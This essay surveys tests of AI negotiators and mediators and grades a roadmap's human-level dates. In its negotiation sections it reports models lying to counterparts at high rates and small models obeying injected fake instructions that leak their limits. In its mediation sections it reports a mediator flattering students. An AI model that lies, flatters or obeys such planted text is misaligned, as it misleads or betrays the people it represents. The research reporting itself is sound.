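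| SnyderMed, a job offer with six issues | Joint value, on a normalised scale | 0.874 | 0.960 |
| Main Street, the price of a property | Share of the gains in completed deals | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Top Talent, a job offer with seven issues | Share of the gains in completed deals | 53.8% | 46.2% |

In SnyderMed, students negotiated in 23 pairs and GPT-5 negotiated with copies of itself. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The comparison measures how well two negotiators of the same kind find joint gains. Copies of one model may understand each other unusually well, as copies of Cicero probably did, so GPT-5 might not find the same gains with a person or a different model.

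Main Street took place in the last lecture of the negotiation course. The students sold a small property to GPT-5, which took about 60% of the gains, and the difference was too large to be a likely accident. But the students always played the seller. When Zhu and colleagues rank models against each other, they allow for this kind of problem with a formula:

expected difference in shares = tanh(½ × (skill gap + first-speaker effect + role effect))

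Tanh keeps the answer between −1 and 1. If the two sides were equally skilled and the buyer's role carried an advantage of 0.42, the formula would predict a difference of about 0.21, which is close to GPT-5's 60–40 split. The researchers can estimate the role effect for models because they swap the roles. But in Main Street they varied who spoke first, not who sold, so the result reflects both GPT-5's skill and any effect of being the buyer. Skill is still the more likely explanation, since GPT-5 also clearly led the other models in a different case about a single price.

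Top Talent was the students' final assignment, which they did on their own time after targeted coaching on cases with several issues. They played both roles and took slightly more than GPT-5. The main analysis covered only 40 negotiations, so the difference could easily be chance, but a test this small could also miss a real advantage of several points. The result shows that GPT-5 was competitive with these students, but not that it was equally good.

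In Top Talent, the researchers also gave GPT-5 scaffolding, extra software that tracks what each side seems to want and plans a goal and tactics for every round. In SnyderMed, scaffolding raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.800, significantly below the students' score, to 0.903. It raised GPT-5's score only from 0.960 to 0.970, and in Main Street its effect on GPT-5 was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 would therefore probably have done about as well in Top Talent without scaffolding, but no student negotiated against that version.

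All three comparisons use trained students as the human standard. After a semester of instruction, these students should be better negotiators than most lay people, but few are likely to have a professional negotiator's experience. They were doing class exercises and an assignment, with none of their own money at stake. A professional would also know the market and would rarely have to finish in six typed rounds.

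*PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announces agents that "outperform trained Yale MBAs". That claim fits the result on price but not the one for Top Talent. The term "AGI-level" is harder to defend, because the evidence concerns only one of the many tasks expected of a general AI. The results also cover only 13 of the 326 models the researchers started with, after they dropped those that couldn't complete a deal or couldn't walk away when no good deal existed.

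### What a high deal rate hides

In the benchmark TERMS-Bench, 13 models each negotiate 1,800 times with a programmed counterpart that has a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude took much more than Doubao, although the two reached deals at almost the same rate.

With each counteroffer, the program moves its price a fraction of the way towards its limit, with a little random variation. If a seller's limit is 60 and its last price was 100, a fraction of 25% lowers its price to 90 and then to 82.50. The fraction is higher for an urgent seller and lower for an aggressive one. A language model puts these decisions into words but can't change them. Every model tested faces the same series of simulated opponents, so a difference in results can't come from one model having easier opponents.

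Claude Opus 4.6 took 69% of the available value when a deal was possible, counting failed negotiations as zero, while GPT-5.5 took 61% and GPT-4o-mini 19%. A fixed rule that gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with every offer took 39%, better than GPT-4o-mini but far worse than the two stronger models. Eleven of the models finished in nearly the same order when the researchers repeated the test with price histories for 831 Amazon products.

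A third of the negotiations had no zone of possible agreement. The program never goes beyond its own limit, so a deal in one of these means the model accepted a loss. Qwen3.6-Plus did so about once in 600 negotiations, and the other twelve models never did. No people took part in TERMS-Bench, so even its best score can't be compared with human performance.

Bergemann and colleagues had five leading models haggle with each other in 15,000 negotiations, with every model playing both buyer and seller. The best model took the largest share of the gains and also had the highest deal rate. It opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to close.

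Opening high can work when a seller doesn't know how much the buyer would pay. Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's limit is either 100 or 60. If the seller opens at 95 and comes down slowly, he may get 80 from the first kind of buyer and 55 from the second. If he opens at 55, he can't get more than 55 from either. But he has to keep coming down, or he will lose the second buyer.

The most accommodating model did worst as a buyer, with the smallest share of the gains and the lowest deal rate. This is consistent with the MIT result, because a warm agent doesn't have to concede quickly, as Therapist 2.0 showed. Weaker models did well only on expensive items, where the zone of possible agreement was wide enough to make up for poor tactics.

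Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models to negotiate. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against a strong model brought the deal rate back up but lost some of the gains. The reward at this stage didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance, so the models learned to close deals. Deal rate is a poor target for training as well as a poor measure.

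In December 2026 Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported it without naming the models or researchers. This is almost certainly the same study, since both numbers match and four of its five researchers work at Yale. PieArena also comes partly from Yale but is a separate project with different models and cases.

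A deal on excellent terms is worth little if the parties can't carry it out. In TradeWar, the simulation by Kong and colleagues, six countries negotiate over tariffs and shares of trade, and their deals play out over five simulated years. If an exporter can supply 80 units but has promised 60 to each of two partners with equal priority, it delivers 40 to each. Both deals still count as agreements, though each partner gets a third less than it was promised. Other deals fail sooner because the parties agree in general language that the simulation can't turn into valid terms.

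Kong and colleagues compared five kinds of agent on how often they reached agreement and on an index of economic health at the end.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Economic index |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75% | 57.1 |
| Language model with memory | 80% | 60.2 |
| The researchers' own agent, TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

Their figures only partly support their conclusion that agreement rate is a poor guide to value. Agreement rate puts the five agents in the same order as the index does, but it misses the size of the differences. A rise in agreement rate from 35% to 75% goes with about 10 more points on the index, and a rise from 80% to 85% with almost 9. TACTIC improved by recording what its earlier deals had delivered. Over 20 repeated simulations its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that forgot between simulations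 reached 65.2. All the language-model agents used GPT-4o-mini, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models could do.

### Which weaknesses remain

The newest models in these benchmarks, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, date from the spring of 2026. Their makers have released stronger models since, so some of the weaknesses may already be smaller.

The clearest remaining weakness is learning about the other side. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to estimate the program's limit, urgency and stance during the talks. Over ten rounds, the leading models' estimates didn't improve, and some got worse. The researchers then gave the models the best estimate that could be calculated from the conversation so far. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the ideal strategy for the simulator, and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling Opus 4.7 the true values closed the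 whole gap, so the model could act on a known limit but did badly with a range of likely ones. GPT-4o-mini gained little even when it was given the true values.

Bergemann and colleagues still warn that leading models accept deals at a loss and fail to walk away, but in TERMS-Bench this almost never happened, perhaps because the researchers used the highest reasoning setting wherever a model had one. In PieArena, most models nearly always kept to their limits, and the worst, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, did so 95% of the time. However, the screening had already removed models that couldn't walk away.

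Strong models can still be talked into worse prices. In TERMS-Bench, the program's messages sometimes give honest hints about its stance, which ought to help a skilled negotiator. All 13 models did worse with the hints than without them, by between 1 and 6 percentage points of the available value, and for nine of them the loss was unlikely to be due to chance. Friendly wording made the models concede too much, and pressure also made them negotiate poorly. The loss was smaller in the version with Amazon products, where the models could see an ordinary market price, so an outside reference seems to protect them somewhat.

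Lying hasn't declined as models have improved. Zhu and colleagues measured lie rates of 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 11% for Grok 4. The rates depend heavily on what is being negotiated. OpenAI's o4-mini-high lied 6% of the time when there were several issues to settle and 47% when there was only a price. When only the price is at stake, a negotiator has little to argue with except costs, deadlines and rival quotes that the other side can't check.

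Lying brought only a small advantage. An agent whose lie rate was 30 percentage points higher than its opponent's took, on average, about one point more of the gains. Models with better reputations tended to take a smaller share, so someone buying a negotiating agent may have to choose between a good price and a partner who wants to deal again.

The models have largely overcome some simpler faults. GPT-4.1 calculated correctly only 5% of the time, while GPT-5 was almost perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 80% of the time, but only 57% in cases with several issues when it also had to handle the scaffolding. Its final terms were in a valid format only 62% of the time, often because it added an explanation to otherwise correct terms. A company could fix formatting errors with ordinary software, but an agent that miscalculates the value of a contract is more dangerous.

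False instructions are harder to assess. Inject+Voss's trick worked on GPT-4o-mini, and the fake administrator's command in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment worked on Mistral-Small. Both are small, older models, so the strongest current ones may resist these particular attacks. But an agent that negotiates with strangers has to read whatever they send, and revealing its limit even once can decide the price.

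### Real goods and real suppliers

In December 2025 Anthropic had copies of Claude trade on behalf of 69 of its employees. Each employee had $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell (The Decoder, *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*). The copies wrote the ads, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

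Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Across 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Anthropic found that an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each gap is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The employees with Haiku got worse deals but didn't seem to notice.

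Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace* reports that only one of the marketplace's four runs was real, and that every agent in that run used Opus. The price gaps therefore come partly from sales that nobody carried out. The real run shows that agents can complete small sales among colleagues without supervision. Anthropic was testing its own product. It compared one model with another, so the experiment doesn't show whether the employees would have done better by haggling themselves.

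Research with older models found a smaller penalty for having the weaker agent, with buyers paying about 2% more, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. It also gives an example of a more expensive mistake, in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000 and the agent bought it for $900.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up in which employees at six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for one they would like. After a five-minute chat, the agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. According to Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Spohrer's personal mediator would have to overcome the same problem, which better bargaining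 wouldn't solve.

In both experiments, Anthropic found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Instructions made a large difference in the MIT competition, but the two findings are compatible. The MIT entrants all used one model and wrote whole strategies, some of them extreme, whereas the employees in the first Anthropic experiment mostly asked for a style, such as friendly or tough. Tough sellers in that experiment got higher prices, but Anthropic attributes this to their higher opening prices.

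Large companies already use automated negotiators with their suppliers. According to *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Walmart began using a system from the company Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff couldn't have handled one by one. GlobeNewswire reports that Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone all use AI agents for supplier deals at scale, but it gives no savings figures and no comparison with human buyers. Walmart's system also predates most current language models, so its adoption isn't evidence about them.

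In these deployments, machines face professional negotiators employed by many of the suppliers. But even a mediocre negotiator could save Walmart money on contracts its staff would otherwise have left alone. Walmart's size also gives its agent bargaining power unrelated to its skill. A company could separate these effects from skill by randomly assigning similar contracts to the machine and to experienced buyers, then comparing the prices, the other terms and whether the supplier delivered. An independent team would need to check the results before anyone could say that the machine had reached a professional standard.

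## Tests of AI as a mediator

Language models can already do parts of a mediator's job, such as drafting a statement that a group will support, better than untrained people can. The evidence about whole disputes is weaker. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) found that an AI mediator calmed people down but didn't significantly change how often they reached agreement. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared an AI with professionals, but only in the private talks that come before a mediation. All of these mediators are neutral third parties, unlike Spohrer's personal go-between.

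### The steps of a mediation

A dispute in *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) shows what mediation involves. A buyer orders a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and complains that the wrong one arrived. The seller replies that the listing was accurate and that all sales are final. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they now have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

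| Step | In the jersey dispute | What a test could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Hear each side | Ask both people what happened, separately if necessary | Whether each feels heard, and whether the mediator's summary is accurate |
| Find the interests behind the positions | Learn that the seller worries about his reputation as well as the money | How well the mediator's guess matches the priorities each person stated in private |
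| Decide when to speak | Step in when the insults start, and keep quiet during progress | The delay after the talks go wrong, and the number of needless interruptions |
| Reframe | Turn "you're a thief" into a question about the listing | Whether the next few messages are less angry |
| Propose | Suggest a refund in return for removing a review | Whether both people would gain from the proposal |
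| Keep confidences | Avoid revealing that the buyer would take half the money | Whether the seller can find this out by questioning the mediator |
| Leave the decision to the parties | Accept a refusal | Whether people felt free to refuse, and whether the mediator kept pressing them |

Mediators often take the first two steps in a private meeting with each side, but many skip this meeting. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% held no substantive talks before the session in civil cases, and 61% held none in family cases. To fill this gap, they built a system from several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One copy talks to a person in the dispute, one estimates that person's priorities, one checks each reply before it goes out, and one writes a report for the human mediator.

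In one test, 38 students prepared for a quarrel with two roommates about chores, noise and guests. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes, 20 of them with an AI mediator and 18 with a professional. The AI was better at working out what the students wanted, with a typical error 36% smaller than the professionals'. But it agreed with them too readily. About 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19% of the professionals'. Afterwards, the students who had talked to a professional rated the disputed issues as less important than before, while those who had talked to the AI rated them as slightly more important, which makes the next meeting harder.

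Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and ask how a roommate might see things. In a second group of 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 17%. The roommates were fictional, so neither group had a joint session, and nobody knows whether better preparation would have led to better agreements.

Keeping confidences has received much less attention. Hale and Gratch gave their mediators both sides' priorities but didn't report whether the mediators revealed them. *SoCRATES*, a benchmark of simulated disputes by Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), gave the mediator no private information, so it couldn't test this. A direct test would be easy to build. Researchers could tell the mediator in confidence that the buyer will accept half the money, then have the seller try to learn this. They would also need to check the mediator's proposals, because suddenly suggesting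 exactly half would reveal the secret.

### ProMediate

Simulated parties allow researchers to run the same dispute many times with different mediators. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses six cases, each with several parties and issues, from the teaching materials of Harvard Law School's negotiation programme. In one, a drug company and a health insurer are deadlocked over the terms of a contract for a new drug, including the size of the discount.

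Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 plays all the parties. The researchers set the difficulty by telling the parties how to behave. The parties accommodate each other or avoid contentious topics in the easy cases, have no particular attitude in the medium ones, and compete in the hard ones.

The mediator follows the conversation and chooses when to speak. A generic version uses two simple prompts, one to decide when to intervene and one to decide how. A specialised version looks for four kinds of trouble: different perceptions of the issues, negative emotions, poor reasoning and communication failures. It rates how urgent the trouble is and speaks only if the rating passes a threshold. It then rates three strategies and uses the highest-rated one.

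To measure consensus, GPT-4.1 identifies each party's position on each issue. It then rates how closely each pair of parties agrees, from 0 to 1, taking account of their goals, understanding, terms, tone and how they make decisions. Consensus change is the average rating over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. A rise from 0.40 to 0.51 is a change of 11 percentage points.

| How the parties behave | No mediator | Generic mediator | Specialised mediator |
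|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating (easy) | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding (easy) | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set attitude (medium) | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing (hard) | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Each figure is an average of 30 conversations, in percentage points, with GPT-4.1 as the mediator. Liu and colleagues emphasise the hard cases, where the specialised mediator did much better than the generic one. But compared with having no mediator, the specialised one added only about 3.8 points, both when the parties competed and when they accommodated each other. It made no difference in the medium cases, and when the parties were avoiding difficult topics, both mediators did worse than having no mediator. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt a consensus that is already forming. A mediator therefore also needs to know when not to intervene, and an average over all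 the cases would hide a failure to hold back.

The benchmark also measures the mediator's behaviour. It records how quickly the mediator responds to a fall in consensus, how much agreement the parties gain per turn spent on an issue, and whether agreement rises faster in the five turns after an intervention than in the five before. GPT-4.1 also scores each intervention from 1 to 5 on how well it deals with the four kinds of trouble.

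*Evaluating Proactive AI Mediators in Multi-Party Conversation with ProMediate*, a Microsoft Research post by Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, gives two reasons for scoring a mediator's skill separately from consensus. The parties may stubbornly reject a sensible suggestion, which would unfairly lower the mediator's score if only consensus were measured. Good mediation also sometimes brings a hidden disagreement into the open, which lowers consensus for a while.

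The skill score had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether an intervention worked. It also barely distinguished the two mediators. All the averages were between 4.2 and 4.5, and the generic version scored higher in two of the four settings. Stubborn parties and useful disagreements could explain this, but the score could also be a poor measure of skill.

Some evidence casts doubt on the measures. When Yun and colleagues compared ProMediate's consensus ratings with those of two experts, the correlation was only 0.37 over the course of a conversation and 0.43 at the end. They were promoting a rival scoring method, which reached 0.82 and 0.80. Liu and colleagues had found better results for their own method: human judges agreed with it 91% of the time about which of two excerpts showed more consensus. But choosing between two excerpts is easier than rating every exchange.

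### Harder simulated disputes

Yun and colleagues' method changes the score for an issue only when the parties discuss it, so remarks about the refund can't affect the score for the apology. They based 40 disputes in eight fields on real conflicts, and kept only disputes that had failed to settle in three trial runs without a mediator. They measured how much of the remaining disagreement each mediator removed. If agreement reaches 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the mediator has removed 0.2 of the remaining 0.6, or 33%.

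The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34%, and the worst, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, averaged 16%. Most of the eight were small or older models, so the strongest current ones may do better. The two models that responded fastest to a fall in consensus were among the least useful, as they interrupted often without changing much.

The type of dispute affected the results more than the choice among the better models. On average, the mediators closed 41% of the gap in disputes between buyers and sellers, 22% in international disputes and 17% in disputes inside an organisation. Most tests have used disputes between buyers and sellers, so they probably make AI mediators look better than they are. The mediators also did much worse when the parties competed, scoring 19 to 64 points lower than in the ordinary version of the same disputes.

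Other simulations try to measure more than consensus. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) scores legal mediations on success, consensus, each party's satisfaction and the risk that the case will go to court. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) covers online flame wars. Three models draft principles for judging each argument, people check the principles, and another model uses them to score the mediator from 1 to 10. The criteria are sensible, but a language model does the scoring in both cases, and its rating of a simulated party's satisfaction is only a guess about how a real person would feel.

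### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind ran the largest experiments with people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a system called the Habermas Machine on a total of 5,734 people in the UK. The system writes statements for groups that disagree about public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

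Each person first writes a short opinion in private. One language model then drafts a number of group statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a follow-up essay, gives 32 as an example. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to run a simulated election. The people then rank the leading drafts and criticise the winner in private, and the system writes new versions to address their criticisms.

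The election uses a rule that stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five people want to lower the voting age and two don't, and the system has written two nearly identical drafts in favour and one against. If the supporters split two to one between their drafts, counting only first choices gives a tie between the more popular draft in favour and the draft against. Comparing the drafts in pairs avoids the tie, because either draft in favour beats the one against by three votes to two.

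To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for every statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference between the two sets in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

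This is a modest lead over members of the public rather than professional mediators. The underlying model, Chinchilla, is old, so a newer system trained the same way would probably do better.

The process also brought people's opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average, but didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. A citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results. Revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up 29% of the groups on average.

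Some of the effect may come from the procedure of collecting views in private and offering everyone a common text, whether an AI or a person writes it. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement won.

A more basic objection is that people can agree on a text without settling their dispute. The neighbours arguing over a fence could both endorse a statement that costs should be fair and still not know who will pay. Nobody in the experiments had to pay anything or give anything up. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement they don't entirely agree with because they think the process was fair. They also say the system can't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. The follow-up essay leaves out gathering opinions and managing live conversation, which are a large part of a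 mediator's work.

People working through a machine may also miss the chance to get to know each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Relationships matter even more for neighbours or colleagues, who have to keep dealing with each other after the mediation ends.

### Disputes with people in them

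Online dispute resolution, in which people settle disputes through a website instead of a meeting or hearing, is a natural early use for AI mediators because the messages are already in text and many of the disputes are too small to justify paying a human mediator. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues had 4,061 people from over 75 countries role-play one such dispute, the KODIS dispute, either with each other or with GPT-4.

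They chose a dispute because the people in one are already tied to each other, whereas someone who dislikes a car dealer's offer can go to another dealer. Anger also tends to provoke more anger in a dispute, though it can win concessions when people negotiate a new deal, as Pilot's designers intended.

The original KODIS role-plays had no mediator. Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, gave the recorded conversations to a GPT model and asked whether it would have intervened. It said it would more often when people were frustrated or ended in deadlock. People who compared its messages with those of novice human mediators thought the model's were more likely to lead to a resolution. A similar study, *Robots in the Middle*, used 50 hypothetical disputes. EDRM's *Can AI Replace Human Mediators?* points out that none of the people in the comparison was a professional mediator.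 In both studies, the dispute could not continue after the mediator's message, so the researchers couldn't see whether the message worked.

Hale and Gratch tested the mediator in live conversations. In their version of the jersey dispute, 164 people played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had none. In the AI condition, a small version of GPT-5 rated the need to intervene after every message, and the full GPT-5 wrote a message if the rating was above seven out of ten.

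The seller or the buyer walked away in 47% of the disputes with the AI mediator, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human one. With only 50 to 59 disputes in each condition, differences of this size could easily be chance. A larger experiment would be needed to tell whether AI mediators prevent some of these failures.

The AI did better on other measures. After it spoke, the sellers' negative emotions fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not fall significantly with the human mediators, or in disputes without a mediator at the points where the AI would have spoken. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Its suggestions were more specific too. For example, it suggested a full refund if the buyer paid for the return, while one human mediator just told the two sides that they would have to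 compromise.

When the two sides' priorities differed most, and there was more to gain from a trade, sellers scored higher with the AI than with a human mediator. Joint value was also higher with the AI, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

The emotional results are less certain than they look because GPT-4.1 rated the emotions. Its ratings correlated moderately with people's for anger (0.58) but very weakly for sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03), and all three emotions counted towards the negative score. The buyer was also a language model, which may have responded to another model's suggestions more readily than an angry human customer would.

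Tests in people's own disputes are much smaller. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) describes AI interventions in arguments that couples have by text message. Seven couples used the system in real conflicts after a trial with simulated ones. They could use another channel for anything too sensitive, which was the right precaution but probably kept the most serious conflicts out of the results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), live groups divided money between charities with an AI facilitator, and members rated each round and the facilitator. This is closer to a working meeting than to a quarrel, since no member has wronged another.

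### Why a mediator is hard to score

The jersey dispute shows that mediation is difficult even when everybody's priorities are known. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, each side divided 100 points among its aims. The buyer gave 57 to a refund, 16 to removing the seller's review, 14 to keeping its own review and 13 to an apology. The average seller gave about 39 to refusing a refund, 30 to removing the buyer's review, 16 to keeping his own and 15 to an apology. Neither side loses points by apologising, so every settlement below includes apologies from both.

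| Settlement | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Total | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, both reviews removed | 86 | 45 | 131 | 3,870 |
| Full refund, only the buyer's review removed | 70 | 61 | 131 | 4,270 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed | 57.5 | 64.5 | 122 | 3,709 |
| No refund, both reviews removed | 29 | 84 | 113 | 2,436 |

The first two settlements have the same total but divide it differently, so joint value can't decide between them. The Nash product favours leaving the seller's review in place. Mediator.ai's makers say it finds compromises by this kind of calculation. Even if it works as they claim, the result depends on what people say they want. Suppose the seller pretends that refusing a refund is worth 60 points to him, and gives 20 to removing the buyer's review and 10 to each of his other aims. The partial refund then has the largest product. The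 lie raises the real value of the seller's outcome from 61 points to 64.5 and lowers the buyer's by 12.5.

None of these numbers depends on who is telling the truth about the listing. If the seller described the jersey accurately, he may have good reason to resent paying a full refund, which the two settlements with the highest total both require. If he changed the listing after the sale, a partial refund may be too little for the buyer. Unlike a judge, a mediator usually doesn't have to find out which account is true, but people care about the truth when they decide whether a settlement was fair.

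A settlement may also fail later; for example, the buyer could take the refund and post the same review under another name. KODIS and the simulations can't detect this because they stop when the parties agree or give up. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues ask people how they feel about the outcome, the process, themselves and the other person, because such feelings predict better than points whether people will keep an agreement. But somebody would still have to contact the parties months later to find out whether they had kept it.

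Researchers cannot judge a mediator's neutrality from one dispute, since a good settlement may favour the side with the stronger case. They would have to run many matched disputes, swapping the parties' roles, names or writing styles, and check whether the results change. The essay on the Habermas Machine warns that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Such a mediator could count everyone's vote equally and still treat some people unfairly because it misunderstood what they wanted.

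Yun and colleagues chose consensus as their main measure partly because they could score it consistently. They accept that fairness, satisfaction and restored trust also matter, but these depend on how the parties feel and are harder to measure reliably. Like the settlement rate, a score for consensus alone would reward a mediator for pressuring the weaker side.

### Whether trust is part of the skill

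A mediator's suggestions matter only if people trust the mediator enough to listen, and some of that trust comes from how the mediator behaves. In Bergen and Kraus's first experiment, students' trust rose by 0.67 points on a five-point scale after a conversation with the AI, and by 0.64 after one with a professional. A benchmark can measure this ability to earn trust in ten minutes.

But people can trust a mediator for bad reasons. When Bergen and Kraus made their system less flattering, trust rose by only 0.41 points, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. The groups were small, so the difference between the two versions may be due to chance. If it is real, a developer who aimed for the highest trust score would bring back the flattery that seemed to make people less flexible.

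The rest of the trust depends on who backs the mediator and what rules bind it. People may accept a stranger's help because a court or a mutual friend recommended them, because rules protect what they say in private, or because they can complain if the mediator breaks those rules. An online shop and an independent charity could run the same AI, and a customer in a dispute with the shop would have good reason to trust only the charity's. The essay on the Habermas Machine makes a related argument about politics, that a system whose workings nobody can see may lack legitimacy even if its statements are good. It calls for continuous checks that the system treats people fairly.

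Researchers could separate the two kinds of trust by keeping the AI the same and changing only what people know about it. They might tell one group that the seller's platform runs the AI mediator and another that a court appointed it. Any difference in how often the groups settled would then come from the institution. Hale and Gratch told the sellers about the AI only afterwards, so their results can't separate the two kinds of trust. Tessler and colleagues told people that an algorithm wrote the group statements, and people still endorsed them, but they had nothing to lose by doing so.

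A benchmark could show that an AI mediates a particular kind of dispute as skilfully as experienced professionals if it used real people on both sides, had professionals mediate the same cases, and checked whether the settlements lasted. It couldn't show that people with something to lose would accept the AI as their mediator, because that depends partly on who runs the AI and who is responsible for its mistakes. A system that mediates well in one court might therefore be useless in another where nobody trusts it.

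## How the roadmap's earlier dates have turned out

Spohrer spaced all the columns three years apart, so his earlier dates are the best evidence on how far to trust 2036. By October 2026, the dates for four columns had passed: 2015, 2018, 2021 and 2024. Skills in the columns for 2027, 2030 and 2033 could have arrived early, but it was too soon to count any of them as late.

In this grading, a system matches a test when it first equals the human score. By a generous standard, a skill counts as reached once a system does as well as people under fairly easy conditions, such as clear recordings or typed conversation, even if it still fails in harder ones. "On time" means within a year of the slide's date. The columns are three years apart, so each year is on time for exactly one column. Each column from 2018 to 2030 counts as a single skill, named by its heading.

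### Speech, images and translation (2015)

Spohrer drew the slide in 2017, so this column describes the recent past and isn't really a forecast, but it shows how loosely he used "human level".

The test for speech is CHiME, a series of challenges in recognising speech against background noise. Barker, Marxer and colleagues report that the best entries in the 2015 challenge cut the word error rate from 33.4% to 5.8%. When researchers at Baidu paid people online to transcribe real recordings from the same challenge, those people got about 12% of the words wrong. Machines therefore did better than the human figure in 2015, though they had the advantage of several microphones.

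The organisers then made CHiME much harder. The first four challenges used sentences read aloud by one person at a time, and the fifth used real dinner parties recorded from across the room. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reports that machines now equal or beat people on several standard tests with a close microphone and a single speaker. But on recordings of office meetings released in 2005, the best systems still get more than about 20% of the words wrong when they also have to work out who is speaking.

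The best-known claim of human-level speech recognition is based on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported an error rate of 5.8% for Microsoft's system and 5.9% for professional transcribers. They got the human figure by adding the recordings to a transcription company's weekly work without comment. IBM thought 5.9% was too high and hired its own transcribers, who made about 5.1% errors. Its paper, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), said that parity on Switchboard was "not achieved yet". Microsoft's system reached 5.1% later that year. Speech recognition was therefore on time by Microsoft's human figure but late by IBM's, which was lower by less than one word in a hundred.

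The test for images is ImageNet, where a system gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belongs to. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, compared with 5.1% for a person. The human figure came from one annotator, who had trained on similar pictures and labelled 1,500 of them. Many of the categories are hard for people, including 120 kinds of dog. He, Zhang and colleagues warned that their result didn't mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects.

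Translation came later. In March 2018 Microsoft claimed that its system matched human translators on Chinese-to-English news from WMT, the field's main annual contest. Its judges had rated sentences one at a time, and other researchers soon found that judges preferred the human translations when they saw whole documents. Even if Microsoft's claim holds, translation arrived three years after the roadmap's date, and Spohrer had described it as already achieved before Microsoft made the claim.

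### Video, memory and reasoning (2018 to 2024)

For video understanding, the test with a clear human score is VQA, though it is an odd test of video because systems answer questions about still pictures. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the Alibaba system that first passed the human score, with 81.26 against 80.83. The system did so three years after the roadmap's date, and it needed separate modules for reading text and telling the time from clocks.

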